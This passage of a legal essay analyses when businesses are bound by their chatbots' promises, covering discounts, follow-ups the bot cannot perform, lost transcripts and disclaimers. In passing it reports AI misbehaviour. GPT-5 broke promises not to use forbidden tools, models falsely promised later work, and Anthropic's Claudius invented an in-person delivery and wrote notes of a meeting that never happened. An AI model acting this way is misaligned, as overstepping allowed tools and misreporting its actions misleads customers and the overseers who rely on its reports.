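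By that standard, the passenger is still in a good position. So is a customer who haggles with a "sales adviser" bot and gets another 5% off, since shops do bargain with customers. A customer who gets a discount by pressing a bot for an hour, after it has repeatedly refused, has more reason to doubt the offer. Someone who lies to the bot about what a manager has agreed to, or tells it to ignore its instructions, has very little excuse for relying on what it then promises.

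In a case like Hamm, where the aim is to stop a misleading practice, it seems more relevant whether ordinary customers would get the same answer. If a consumer association needed twenty leading questions to get a false statement from the assistant, that would be weak evidence that the business was misleading the public.

### Discounts of 10, 40 and 99 per cent

Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's bot, which is supposed to encourage sales but has no approved discounts, whether there is any money off the $900 sofa. She does not try to trick the bot, and she orders at the price it gives her. If the words otherwise make a contract, the likely results are:

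| Discount | Price | Under article 8 | Under unilateral mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $810 | The shop is bound because it could have expected this | The shop is bound |
| 40% | $540 | The shop is probably bound because she had little reason for suspicion | The shop is probably bound unless she knew |
| 99% | $9 | The shop is not bound unless it could have expected this | The shop is not bound if she knew, as a court would normally infer |

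The 10% discount is close to a promise the shop merely regrets. Shops often give discounts of this size to make a sale, and this shop told its bot to encourage sales.

Whether the shop is bound by the 40% discount depends more on the facts. A shop that holds a 40% sale every January could have expected the bot to offer one in March, but a shop that never cuts its prices might honestly not have expected it. Even then, the customer has probably seen furniture advertised at 40% off elsewhere. The shop would have a better case if she had read a notice that the bot could not change prices, or had ordered 50 sofas to resell. Asking the bot whether it was sure would not help her much, because its second answer comes from the same model as its first.

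A customer promised 99% off is in almost the same position as the people who bought printers for $66. Her best argument would be that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. That would be plausible if the shop had advertised "crazy deals from our bot", but not if she had just opened a support chat.

The two rules can lead to different results even at 99%. Suppose the customer is naive enough to believe that the shop is being generous. Under the rule in the printer case, the contract is not void, because she doesn't know about the mistake. A court couldn't set it aside in equity either, because she has done nothing improper. So in Singapore she could keep the sofa. Under article 8 she would probably lose it, because a reasonable person would have known that the shop did not expect to sell a sofa for $9.

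If the shop's bot had sold another sofa for $9 the week before and the shop had done nothing about it, the shop could have expected the second sale. Article 8 would then not protect the shop, even from a customer who knew the price was wrong. The shop would have to rely on the law of mistake, and the customer could reply that the shop had accepted the risk by leaving the bot running.

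## Promises that outlast the conversation

Unless the law of mistake releases the furniture shop, the shop owes the customer a sofa at the price its bot quoted, even though a new session of the bot the next morning has no record of the conversation. The missing memory doesn't cancel the promise, but it makes the shop more likely to fail to deliver and makes it harder for the customer to prove what the shop promised.

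### Why the end of a session changes so little

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a human agent's actual authority ends when the agent dies, but this affects only what the agent could have done afterwards. If a clerk sells a sofa on Monday and dies on Tuesday, the shop still has to deliver it. The end of a chat session is a much smaller event than a death, so it doesn't release the shop either. The customer doesn't need to settle the philosophical question of whether tomorrow's session would be the same promisor, because her contract is with the shop.

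The shop doesn't have to know about the promise either. Liability for breaking a contract normally doesn't depend on fault, so a business that misses a deadline is in breach even if none of its employees knew about it.

In common-law countries, an unaccepted offer made face to face or by telephone normally lapses when the conversation ends, unless the speaker indicates otherwise. A chat is fairly similar. If the bot offers 10% off and the customer leaves without replying, she probably can't accept a week later. If the bot wrote that the price was good until Friday, she can accept until then, unless the shop withdraws the offer first.

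### A follow-up that nobody can send

Suppose a customer asks the shop's bot when an oak table will be back in stock, and it replies, "I'll check with the warehouse and email you tomorrow." The bot has no connection to the warehouse and can't send email.

The model can't keep this promise alone. The shop's application would have to query the warehouse, run the model again when the answer arrived, and send the result to a saved address. OpenAI offers a feature that lets a model continue its reply during a slow lookup like this, but according to OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, the deployer's application still has to do the lookup and include the result in a later request. If the shop hasn't built this into its application, nothing happens after the bot's reply.

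The shop may still owe the customer an email. The law can excuse a business when performance is impossible, but not merely because the business chose a tool that can't do the job. Here, an employee could phone the warehouse and write to her in five minutes. A bigger obstacle to her claim is that she probably gave nothing in return for the promise and loses little if no email comes. Her claim would be stronger if the bot had taken a $50 deposit to reserve a table and promised to email her when it arrived.

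She can also complain that the message was misleading when the bot wrote it, because a promise to email her implies that the shop has some way of sending email. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), where company directors misled investors about how they would use borrowed money, English judges accepted that a statement about the future can contain a false statement about the present. The directors had lied about their intentions, which would be awkward to look for in a chatbot. A court can more easily check ability instead, by looking at the tools and settings the bot had at the time.

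Several common phrases can be tested in this way:

| What the assistant writes | What it implies about the present | When that is false from the start | How it can fail later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will remember that." | Software will save the fact and supply it again | The assistant has no memory feature, or the user has turned it off | The saved note expires |
| "I will get back to you." | Software can restart the assistant and reach the user | There is no scheduler, or no way to send a message | The scheduled task fails |
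| "I will keep working on this." | A job is running or will start | Nothing runs after the reply | The job crashes overnight |
| "I will tell the team." | The assistant can send a message to a person | It has no such connection | The team never reads the message |

Whether an assistant without a memory feature can truthfully say "I will remember" depends on how long the user needs it to remember. A user who is planning a dinner and asks it to remember that one guest is vegetarian may need this only until the menu is finished. The promise is then true, because the fact stays in the text of the session. It would be misleading if the user had asked the assistant to remember this for next Christmas.

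To recover money for a false implication, the customer must also show that the shop was careless, that they reasonably relied on the implication, and that they suffered a loss as a result. Carelessness may be the easiest to show, because the shop chose the bot's tools and could have checked whether the bot made promises that required tools it didn't have.

### Developers' rules and test results

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), requires an assistant to be forthright about its capabilities and actions, especially where a reasonable user might find them surprising or consequential. A bot that promises an email it can't send would normally fall short of this standard. In one example, close to the refund case, a company has told its support bot that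 it may not give refunds. When a customer asks for one, the approved reply is that an in-store associate must authorise it.

The honesty rule is a default that a deployer can override with an explicit instruction, although OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies. The approved examples also include some friendly talk about the future, such as "talk to you soon!" to a user who is signing off and "Your secret's safe with me!" to a user who calls the assistant their favourite AI. Few people would plan anything around the first, but a literal-minded user could misunderstand the second, since the company running the assistant may store the chat.

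These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so finding out how they actually behave requires tests. Tang and colleagues tested directly for false promises to do work later and found that small models without tools often made them.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools. GPT-5 could have kept those promises, so this is closer to a person breaking their word than to a bot promising an email it can't send. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a 2026 report on a later model, includes tests for several deceptive behaviours, such as asking users for unnecessary confirmations. A shop can't use either set of results to estimate how often its own bot will promise an impossible follow-up, because that depends heavily on the bot's tools and instructions.

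### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

On 1 April, Claudius claimed it would deliver products "in person" while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic had not planned this as an April Fool's joke and doesn't fully understand what caused it.

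If an ordinary shop's bot had made this offer, the customer might still be entitled to a delivery. Nobody could expect a program to deliver the goods in person, but a human could bring them, and Andon Labs employees already came to the office to restock the shop. A customer who paid extra for delivery could reasonably expect somebody to bring her order, but not that the person would wear the blazer.

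Claudius also made a more ordinary promise. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future decisions about stock. It could keep this promise because it had a tool for saving notes, which Anthropic and Andon Labs had included because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window. But Claudius would have to save the request and then consult the note when it next ordered stock.

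Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now far behind the best models. But Anthropic attributed many of Claudius's failures to the surrounding software as well as the model, and thought a system for tracking interactions with customers would help. A newer model without such a system would still have trouble keeping a promise it made last month.

### A refund that no system records

The airline example is simpler if the promise is clearly binding. Suppose the passenger also has a $600 complaint about a hotel bill, and the chatbot offers to refund her $420 within ten days if she drops the complaint. She agrees, and the chatbot writes that it has approved the refund, but its software never creates a payment.

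The statement about approval is false as soon as it is made, because none of the airline's systems contains an approval. The promise to pay isn't broken yet, since an employee could still read the chat on day nine and keep the promise by entering the payment by hand.

If no money has arrived by the end of day ten, the airline is in breach. Its finance department may not know about the debt, but the airline would be in the same position if a clerk had written the refund on a slip of paper and lost the slip.

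On day eleven, the passenger opens a new chat. The bot finds no refund under her booking and tells her that the airline never refunds passengers after departure. This answer counts as the airline's statement, just as the promise did, but a business can't cancel a debt by denying it.

If the denial came on day three instead, she might be able to argue that she can end the contract and pursue the $600 complaint again, because a clear refusal to perform before the deadline can allow the other party to end the contract. This would be risky, because a court might not regard one chatbot reply as a clear refusal, especially if she knew that the bot had no record of the agreement. It would be safer to send the original exchange to an employee and ask whether the airline intends to pay.

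### Two sessions with different terms

Contradictory answers are harder, because the customer has two messages from the same business. The outcome depends mostly on whether she had a contract before she saw the second one.

Suppose the furniture shop's bot tells a customer on Monday that delivery is free, and she orders a $900 sofa on that basis. On Tuesday, in a new session, the bot tells her that delivery costs $80. If free delivery was part of Monday's contract, the shop can't add a charge without her agreement. Tuesday's message is at most a request to change the contract, and she can refuse.

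Now suppose she hasn't ordered anything. On Monday the bot offers her the sofa for $810 and promises to hold that price until Friday. On Tuesday, in a new session, it quotes $855. At common law, the shop can usually withdraw the offer despite promising to keep it open. The higher quote probably counts as a withdrawal once she reads it, although she could argue that the bot had no record of the first quote and so wasn't withdrawing anything.

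In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code may give her a better argument. If a merchant offers in a signed record to buy or sell goods and says the offer will stay open, the merchant can't withdraw it during that time, up to three months. She would have to show that the shop had signed the chat message. The shop's name at the end of the message might be enough if the shop meant it as a signature, but a logo at the top of every chat window would be weaker evidence that it meant to sign.

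The lower price might also come second. If the bot quotes $855 on Monday and $810 on Tuesday, the customer can normally accept Tuesday's offer, since shops often reduce prices. The shop has a stronger case if she opened 30 sessions in one evening and kept the lowest quote, because by then she would have good reason to think the bot was producing prices more or less at random.

A customer who receives contradictory statements of policy should be more cautious. The tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't expect a passenger to check a chatbot's answer against another page. But a passenger who has received two opposite answers about refunds knows that at least one is wrong. She would have a harder time showing that she reasonably relied on the answer she preferred, unless she had asked an employee which was right.

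A business can also contradict itself by announcing a change and then not keeping to it. After an employee questioned its discounts, Claudius announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A customer who had seen only the new offer could reasonably accept it. A customer who had read the earlier announcement might wonder whether the offer was valid, but a shop is allowed to bring back a discount.

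### A cancellation that the next session doesn't have

Customers also tell businesses things through chatbots. Suppose a woman types "Please cancel my subscription from today" into a company's support chat, and the bot replies, "Done," but the software doesn't change her account. A month later the company charges her another $30, and when she opens a new session, the bot tells her that the subscription is active.

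Section 15 of UETA, the US model statute on electronic transactions, deals with when a message arrives. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a business has received an electronic record if:

- the record has entered a system that the business has designated, or uses, for receiving records of that type
- the business can retrieve it from that system
- it is in a form that the system can process.

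The Arizona Legislature's *44-7015. Time and place of sending and receipt* also provides that a record can arrive "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". UETA's drafters compared this to a letter the recipient never reads.

This rule seems to fit the cancellation well. The company put the chat window on its website to receive messages from subscribers, and its software could process what she typed. Receipt depends on the moment the message entered the system, and the software had to store her words at least long enough to send them to the model. The company might argue that it couldn't retrieve the message after the session ended, but deleting a message afterwards doesn't mean that it never arrived. The drafters also wanted to stop recipients from avoiding receipt by leaving messages on a server.

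The company has a better argument if it uses the chatbot only to track parcels and tells subscribers to cancel by email. The drafters recognised that people use different addresses for different purposes, so a business notice sent to someone's home address may not count. Even then, the bot's "Done" would help the subscriber. Under section 15, an automatic acknowledgment proves that a message arrived, though not what it contained. The bot's reply would also make it harder for the company to insist on an email after its own system had told her she had cancelled.

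Whether a received notice ends the subscription depends on the contract and other law. UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. If the contract allows her to cancel by chat, the cancellation takes effect even though the next session has no record of it.

### A peanut allergy

Suppose a woman tells a hotel's booking chatbot that her son has a severe peanut allergy. Two days later, a new session recommends the chicken satay, which comes in peanut sauce, and he becomes ill. Showing that the hotel received the message would not be enough, because his claim would probably be for negligence and so would depend on what a careful hotel would have done with the information.

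If she had told a receptionist, agency law would treat the hotel as knowing about the allergy even if the receptionist never told the kitchen. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, a principal is generally treated as knowing what its agent knows, or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute describes a 2018 case in which US appeal judges applied this rule to homeowners whose roofers had opened shingle packages printed with the manufacturer's terms, including an arbitration clause. The homeowners couldn't plead ignorance of the terms because the roofers had notice of them.

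The rule doesn't apply directly to a chatbot, because a program isn't legally an agent even when it serves as an intermediary (Kleinberger, 2011). The vendor that runs the chatbot, being a company, could be the hotel's agent, but the guest would then have to show that the vendor knew or had reason to know about the allergy and that handling such information was part of its job.

The hotel might also argue that its chatbot had forgotten. DeMott (2003) explains in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* that a principal isn't treated as knowing a fact that its agent once knew but had forgotten by the time the agent acted. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, cites an 1889 New York case about a lawyer who handled so many mortgages that he had apparently forgotten one by the time he acted for another client.

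That argument is weaker than it looks. The lawyer had learned about the mortgage while working for someone else and had no duty to remember it for a client he didn't yet have, whereas the guest gave her information to the hotel's chatbot for use during a stay there. DeMott also thinks courts should presume that an agent still remembers something learned recently, because agents can benefit from forgetting bad news.

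A further rule covers notifications, which are messages sent to affect legal rights and duties. A notification to an agent with authority to receive it normally counts as notice to the principal, whether or not the agent passes it on. The subscriber's cancellation is a clear example. The guest's mention of an allergy is less formal, but the guest also meant to inform the hotel, not one particular clerk.

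These rules are still about human or corporate agents, so a court might simply treat the chatbot as the hotel's tool. The guest's message would then have gone straight to the hotel, like a note through its letterbox, and the question would be whether the hotel was careless not to use the information. This seems better than treating the chatbot as a forgetful employee. It also prevents a hotel from improving its legal position by replacing its receptionists with software that keeps no record of what guests tell it.

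Not every remark a guest makes in a chat puts the hotel on notice. If the chatbot asks guests about dietary needs, the hotel should have a way to get the answers to the kitchen. If the chatbot only handles parking and a guest mentions an allergy in passing, the hotel has a better defence, unless the chatbot replied that it would tell the kitchen. A court might also reduce the damages if the mother could easily have mentioned the allergy again when she ordered.

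The hotel may have a good reason not to save a guest's allergy in the chatbot's memory. Under EU data-protection law, an allergy counts as health data, which businesses may use only under stricter conditions. But a hotel that doesn't save this information can have its chatbot tell guests so at once and ask them to contact the restaurant.

### Who has the transcript

For any of these claims, the passenger has to show that the airline's chatbot probably made the promise. The best evidence is normally the transcript, which the airline or its vendor usually has. The developer may have another copy, and the passenger may have one in her browser or inbox if the chat software provides it.

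These copies can disappear quickly. OpenAI keeps saved responses for 30 days by default, whereas in England a person normally has six years to sue for breach of contract. If the airline had no other copy, the transcript could be gone years before the customer's deadline to sue. Some regulated businesses must keep records for much longer than 30 days. US securities brokers, for example, must generally keep business communications for at least three years, but an ordinary shop may have no similar duty for its chats.

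Privacy law gives businesses a reason to delete conversations. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a business may keep personal data only for as long as it needs them. The regulation sets no fixed period for chats, and a business may keep data that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. An airline could therefore justify keeping refund conversations longer than small talk, but it would be hard to justify keeping everything forever.

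The GDPR also helps customers get evidence. The passenger can ask for a copy of her personal data, and the airline normally has one month to respond. If the airline no longer needs the chat but she needs it for a claim, she can ask the airline to keep it. It makes sense to do this as soon as the refund is late.

Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete, because news publishers suing the company wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the order to keep new conversations ended after a few months. In a dispute over one refund, the airline only has to preserve one passenger's chat.

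### Screenshots and missing records

Jake Moffatt had a screenshot of Air Canada's chatbot, which made his case much easier to prove. Screenshots can be faked, since anyone with a web browser can change the words on a page before taking one. A screenshot is more convincing if it shows the whole conversation, with dates and a booking number. It also helps if the customer acted as though the promise was real, for instance by emailing the airline the next day to confirm the $420.

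Under UETA, a court can't exclude a record solely because it is electronic, but the customer still has to offer some evidence that it is genuine, and her own testimony may be enough. If the airline thinks she invented the conversation, it is in the best position to produce the real transcript.

A chatbot's answer when asked what it promised is nearly worthless as evidence. A new session may have no access to the old conversation, and the chatbot might deny the promise or agree with whatever the passenger suggests. An assistant's saved notes can be wrong too. After the blazer episode, Claudius's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. A business that keeps only the assistant's summary of a chat may therefore have a record of statements that neither party made.

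The airline might try to disprove the promise by asking its chatbot the same question again. Suppose it asks 100 times and the chatbot never offers a refund. If the chatbot makes that mistake in one of every 200 conversations, 100 attempts would still have about a 61% chance of producing no offer. The test would be weaker still if the vendor had changed the model or its instructions since the original chat.

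How a tribunal treats a missing transcript depends largely on why it is missing. If the airline deleted it on a normal schedule before anyone complained, the deletion isn't strong evidence of anything. But the tribunal still has to decide on the evidence it has, and it may believe the passenger.

If a business could easily have produced the transcript and gave no good reason for not doing so, a tribunal can infer that the transcript would have supported the customer. An English court took a similar approach in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), where a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who wouldn't give back the stones. The court told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

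Deleting records after a dispute has begun can lead to penalties. In US federal courts, a business must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it can foresee a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses records that cannot be replaced, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge may not tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the business unless it meant to deprive the other side of them. Small-claims tribunals usually have more freedom to draw their own conclusions from missing records.

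If the passenger complained only to the chatbot, her case is much like the cancelled subscription. If the airline uses the chatbot to receive complaints, hers reached the airline when she typed it, and a court could reasonably expect the airline to have preserved the chat from then on, even if the airline says it never knew there was a dispute.

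## What a disclaimer can and cannot do

To avoid disputes over what its chat assistant told customers, an airline might display "Our assistant can make mistakes" under the chat window. It might also announce that the assistant can't approve refunds, or add a clause about chatbots to its standard terms. People call all three disclaimers, but each answers a different part of a customer's claim, and a court may accept one and disregard another.

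### Four devices with one name

| Device | Example | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy warning | "Answers may be wrong. Please check them." | Reliance: whether it was reasonable to act on the answer |
| Notice about authority | "This assistant can't approve refunds or change prices." | Authority: whether the customer could believe that the assistant had power to commit the business |
| Entire-agreement clause | "These written terms are the whole agreement between us." | Content of the contract: whether the promise is part of it |
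| Exclusion or limit of liability | "We will pay no more than $100 for any loss." | Remedy: what the customer can recover if she proves everything else |

An accuracy warning helps the airline mainly against a tort claim. If the passenger had read it, the airline could argue that she should have checked before letting her $300 insurance claim lapse. The warning is less useful against a contract claim, because the claimant doesn't normally have to prove reliance.

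If an airline notifies a customer that its assistant lacks the authority to approve something, any argument from apparent authority is weaker, because the customer can hardly believe otherwise. Such a notice does little to protect the airline when the assistant describes its rules wrongly. The chatbot in *Moffatt*, for example, approved nothing and only misstated how to apply for a bereavement fare.

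An entire-agreement clause can keep a promise made before the purchase out of the contract. In English law it doesn't by itself prevent a claim for misrepresentation, because that claim is based on a false statement rather than a broken term. The clause may also not cover later promises. If a man accepts an assistant's terms in January and in June the assistant promises him a report, a clause that replaces all earlier agreements doesn't obviously cover that promise.

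With an exclusion of liability, the business may accept that it made and broke the promise but still refuse to pay some or all of the loss. Courts and legislatures usually treat this kind of disclaimer with the most suspicion.

### Notice in time

A contract term binds a customer only if the business gave her fair notice of it before she agreed. In a 1971 English case about a car park ticket machine, the owner couldn't rely on conditions displayed inside the car park, because the contract was complete before the customer had a fair chance to read them. A business has the same problem if its chatbot makes an offer, takes the customer's "yes" and then links to the terms.

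Even a warning that isn't part of a contract can make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on the assistant's promise, but she must have had a real chance to see it before she acted. A warning directly above the box where she types is much better evidence that she had that chance than paragraph 14 of a document she never opened.

A disclaimer's wording also has to be clear. Under the UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, if a term or notice could have different meanings, the one most favourable to the consumer prevails. Suppose a shop's terms require "a member of our team" to confirm any discount, and its chatbot introduces itself as "Sam from the team". A customer promised a discount by the chatbot could argue that a member of the team has confirmed it.

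### When the answer becomes a term

UK law on services goes further than most. Under section 50 of the Act, a contract for a service includes anything the business, or someone acting for it, tells the consumer about the business or the service, if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. Suppose a gym's chatbot tells a woman that she can freeze her membership for free if she is injured, and she joins partly for that reason. The free freeze is part of her contract even if the gym's standard terms set a charge of £15 a month.

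The gym can't remove it with an exclusion clause. Section 57 makes such a clause ineffective against her, even if the gym words it so that no obligation arises in the first place. But the information is subject to any qualification the gym gave her on the same occasion. If the chatbot had added "for the first month only", she would get one free month.

It is unclear whether "answers may be wrong" is a qualification of this kind. The gym could point out that the warning was on the same screen as the answer. The woman could reply that it gave her no information about the cost of a freeze. According to the government's explanatory notes, the exception applies where the business "clearly qualified that information when giving it". Her argument seems better. If a permanent warning were enough, a business could avoid section 50 for everything its chatbot writes, and section 57 would have little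 effect.

Section 50 also covers information that a consumer takes into account when making a decision about the service after buying it. This might help a British passenger in the refund example overcome the problem that she gave nothing new in return for the promise. She would have to show that the message affected a decision about the airline's service, such as turning down a seat on a later flight. Letting an insurance claim lapse probably wouldn't count.

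### Terms that a court may find unfair

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), applies to terms that a business has not individually negotiated with a consumer. A term is unfair if it heavily favours the business over the consumer in a way that good faith doesn't allow. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract still applies if it can work without that term. The UK test is almost the same, but it also applies to negotiated terms and to notices that aren't part of any contract.

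Both laws include a list of terms that may be unfair. Paragraph 17 of the UK list seems especially relevant to chatbots. It covers terms that limit a business's obligation "to respect commitments undertaken by the trader's agents", and terms that make the business's commitments depend on a particular formality.

A shop would have a poor argument for escaping the promise if it objected that a program isn't legally an agent. If the chatbot is only a tool, its commitments are the shop's own, and a term that lets the shop ignore them is even harder to justify. A clause that makes chat promises count only once a manager has confirmed them by email would also fall under the second half of the entry, which doesn't mention agents. But the lists are only indicative, so a court still has to apply the general test.

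The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer regulator, seems unlikely to sympathise with the shop. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), it tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

The CMA's *Unfair contract terms* (2026) gives more detailed guidance, although it covers contracts in general and has no legal force of its own. The regulator is wary of entire-agreement clauses that let a business disown statements a consumer reasonably relied on, including terms that deny employees or agents the authority to make binding statements. It considers the term "No verbal agreements will be honoured" unlikely to be fair. It prefers a term in which the company accepts responsibility for its authorised agents' commitments and asks customers to get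 any changes in writing. A customer with a chat transcript arguably already has the change in writing.

This doesn't rule out every notice about authority. The CMA contrasts two terms about extra work by a company's staff. A term that refuses liability for any such work done without the company's written agreement is probably unfair. A term that explains that staff "are not authorised or qualified to carry out such work", and recommends hiring someone who is, is more likely to be fair because it gives customers accurate information they can use beforehand. The CMA adds that a business may need to make sure its employees know they can't offer such extras. By the same reasoning, a notice that the chatbot can't approve refunds is fairer if the chatbot normally refuses to approve them. If it approves several a day, the notice is inaccurate, and the airline is using it mainly to choose which promises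 to keep.

The CMA's view is that adding "your statutory rights are not affected" does not make an unfair exclusion fair, because few consumers know what the phrase means in practice. A business that gives free advice alongside something it sells must still take care, so it makes no difference that the chatbot's help was free.

Under section 65 of the Act, a business generally can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, however it words the disclaimer. The hotel whose chatbot recommended chicken satay to a boy with a peanut allergy could not rely on a notice that guests use the chatbot at their own risk. Even if his mother knew about the notice, that alone wouldn't mean she had accepted the risk.

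These protections are for consumers, so most of them would not help the shop owner who asked for a report on suppliers, because he was acting for his business. In England he would have to rely on older legislation, which lets a court reject some exclusions between businesses if they are unreasonable.

### An oak table in New York

American law leaves more room for disclaimers. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer in New York that a table is solid oak. She buys it, but it turns out to be veneer. The shop's terms exclude "all warranties, express or implied". The chatbot's claim would normally be an express warranty, which is a statement or promise about the goods that forms part of the basis of the sale.

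*Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (New York State Senate, 2014), part of New York's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, requires a court to read the warranty and the disclaimer as consistent where that is reasonable. Otherwise, the disclaimer has no effect. A court can't reasonably reconcile "this is solid oak" with "we make no promises about this table", so the customer should win on this point.

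But the rule is subject to the parol evidence rule, which limits the use of earlier statements to contradict a final written contract. If the shop's terms include an entire-agreement clause and a court accepts that the parties meant the document to be complete, the customer may be unable to use the chatbot's statement to prove the warranty, even though the disclaimer alone couldn't defeat it. She might still have a claim for misrepresentation.

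The shop can more easily exclude implied warranties, which the law adds even if no one states them. Selling the table "as is" is usually enough. In the UK, a shop can't use its terms to take away a consumer's remedies for goods that don't match their description, so the same customer would have a much simpler case.

### The terms Air Canada never produced

In *Moffatt*, Air Canada tried to use a contractual defence based on its domestic tariff, which contains its terms for carrying passengers within Canada. It described what the tariff supposedly provided but never gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal a copy of the relevant part. The tribunal member held that a "sophisticated litigant" should have known better, and that the airline had not proved its defence.

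Paul Daly pointed out on a mailing list for legal scholars that the airline's representative was an employee and that the tribunal generally doesn't allow lawyers (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024). That may partly explain the omission. In the same discussion of the decision, Kelvin Low wondered whether the tariff contained an entire-agreement clause, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

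The decision doesn't answer either question. Even a valid entire-agreement clause might not have protected the airline, since Moffatt won in tort, which didn't require the chatbot's answer to be a term of the contract. An exclusion covering negligent statements on the website would have been more relevant, but the airline would have had to show that it gave Moffatt fair notice of it.

An accuracy warning might have helped more. A request in the chat window to check the fare rules on the linked page before booking would have given Moffatt the reason for doubt that the tribunal found missing. "Answers may be wrong" is a weaker warning because it applies equally to every answer, so it gives a passenger no particular reason to doubt a reply that includes a deadline and the name of a form.

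The EU directive exempts terms from its unfairness test if they reflect mandatory legislation or international conventions, particularly on transport. This could protect an airline's clause that repeats a treaty's limit on compensation for lost luggage, but not a clause about chatbots that the airline wrote for itself.

### What companies' terms cover in 2026

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, contain three of the four devices. Users agree that answers "may not always be accurate" and should not be their only source of factual information. The terms also include an entire-agreement clause. Finally, they exclude liability for indirect and consequential losses and limit OpenAI's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months.

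If the shop owner used a free account, the limit would be $100, which is $50 less than the cost of his meeting room. If he paid $20 a month for a year, the limit would be $240, but OpenAI could argue that it owes nothing because the room was a consequential loss. These limits apply only as far as the law permits.

OpenAI warns that incorrect or offensive answers don't represent its views, but doesn't expressly tell users that ChatGPT can't make promises on its behalf. If ChatGPT offered a user cash, a court would probably find that OpenAI wasn't bound even without such a notice, for the reasons that defeated Liang's claim in Hangzhou. An express notice would matter more if ChatGPT promised something closer to OpenAI's business, such as a refund of last month's subscription.

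Anthropic's consumer terms have a similar clause on reliance. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, records a warning that an answer can be seriously wrong even when its "level of detail" makes it look accurate. This is better than most warnings because it addresses the kind of detail that makes "$420 to your card within ten days" so convincing. But many users will never read the document that contains it.

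Companies with narrower services use much the same language. The personal-finance company Credit Karma warns that its chatbots' answers may be inaccurate or unsuitable and tells customers to verify them, according to ConductAtlas. Whoop, which sells fitness trackers, describes output as "for informational purposes only".

Advice to verify an answer makes sense when the answer is about the outside world. Liang, for example, could check a campus's location with the university. The advice makes less sense when a company's own chatbot describes what the company will do. The passenger's obvious way to find out whether the airline has approved her refund is to ask the airline, which she has already done by asking its chatbot.

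Terms covering an AI agent's actions put most of the risk on the user. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for what agents do and buy on their behalf. Users must give suitable instructions about purchases, monitor their accounts, and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic also makes users responsible for all actions and warns that these may not "operate as you intended".

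For the laptop buyer, such a clause affects whether she or the agent's provider bears the loss. It doesn't decide whether she owes the seller $15 a month, because the seller isn't a party to those terms. The clause also doesn't quite deny that the provider is her agent. Loyal Agents, a project that compares assistants' terms, found no such express denial in Anthropic's. She could therefore still argue that the provider had agreed to act for her, though a clause making her responsible for every action weakens that argument.

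### Whether people act on warnings

Lawyers often assume that a warning changes what customers believe. The Hamm court, which thought many people particularly trust a computer's answers, didn't consider whether a warning would change that. Some evidence comes from *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues, who had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Even with the first-person wording, participants accepted some wrong answers.

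Kim and colleagues tested doubts attached to particular answers about medical facts. They did not test a permanent notice under a chat window, or a company's promises. Still, if a mild change in wording inside the answer can make that much difference, a general notice that people see every day seems unlikely to have much effect. A chatbot that writes "I have approved your refund" above such a notice also gives the customer a reason to ignore the notice.

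### Cheap answers and who pays for the wrong ones

The best argument for disclaimers is that an imperfect assistant can be better than none. It can answer a passenger at three in the morning, and most of its answers may be right. If a business had to honour every mistake, it might withdraw the service or charge more for tickets. Telling customers that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes is also honest, and lets them decide which answers are important enough to check.

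The objection to a disclaimer is that the business invites customers to rely on the assistant and then denies responsibility for its answers. The business replaced its staff with the assistant because it expected customers to act on those answers. It can also test and correct the assistant, while a customer sees only one conversation.

Suppose an airline handles 10,000 chats a month, and each costs $5 with an employee but 50 cents with an AI assistant. The assistant saves $45,000 a month. If it misleads 100 passengers, who lose $100 each, the airline could compensate all of them and still be $35,000 better off. With an effective disclaimer, the airline keeps the full $45,000 and the passengers bear the $10,000 loss. On these figures, the assistant would save money even without the disclaimer, which only moves the cost of errors from the airline to the passengers who were misled.

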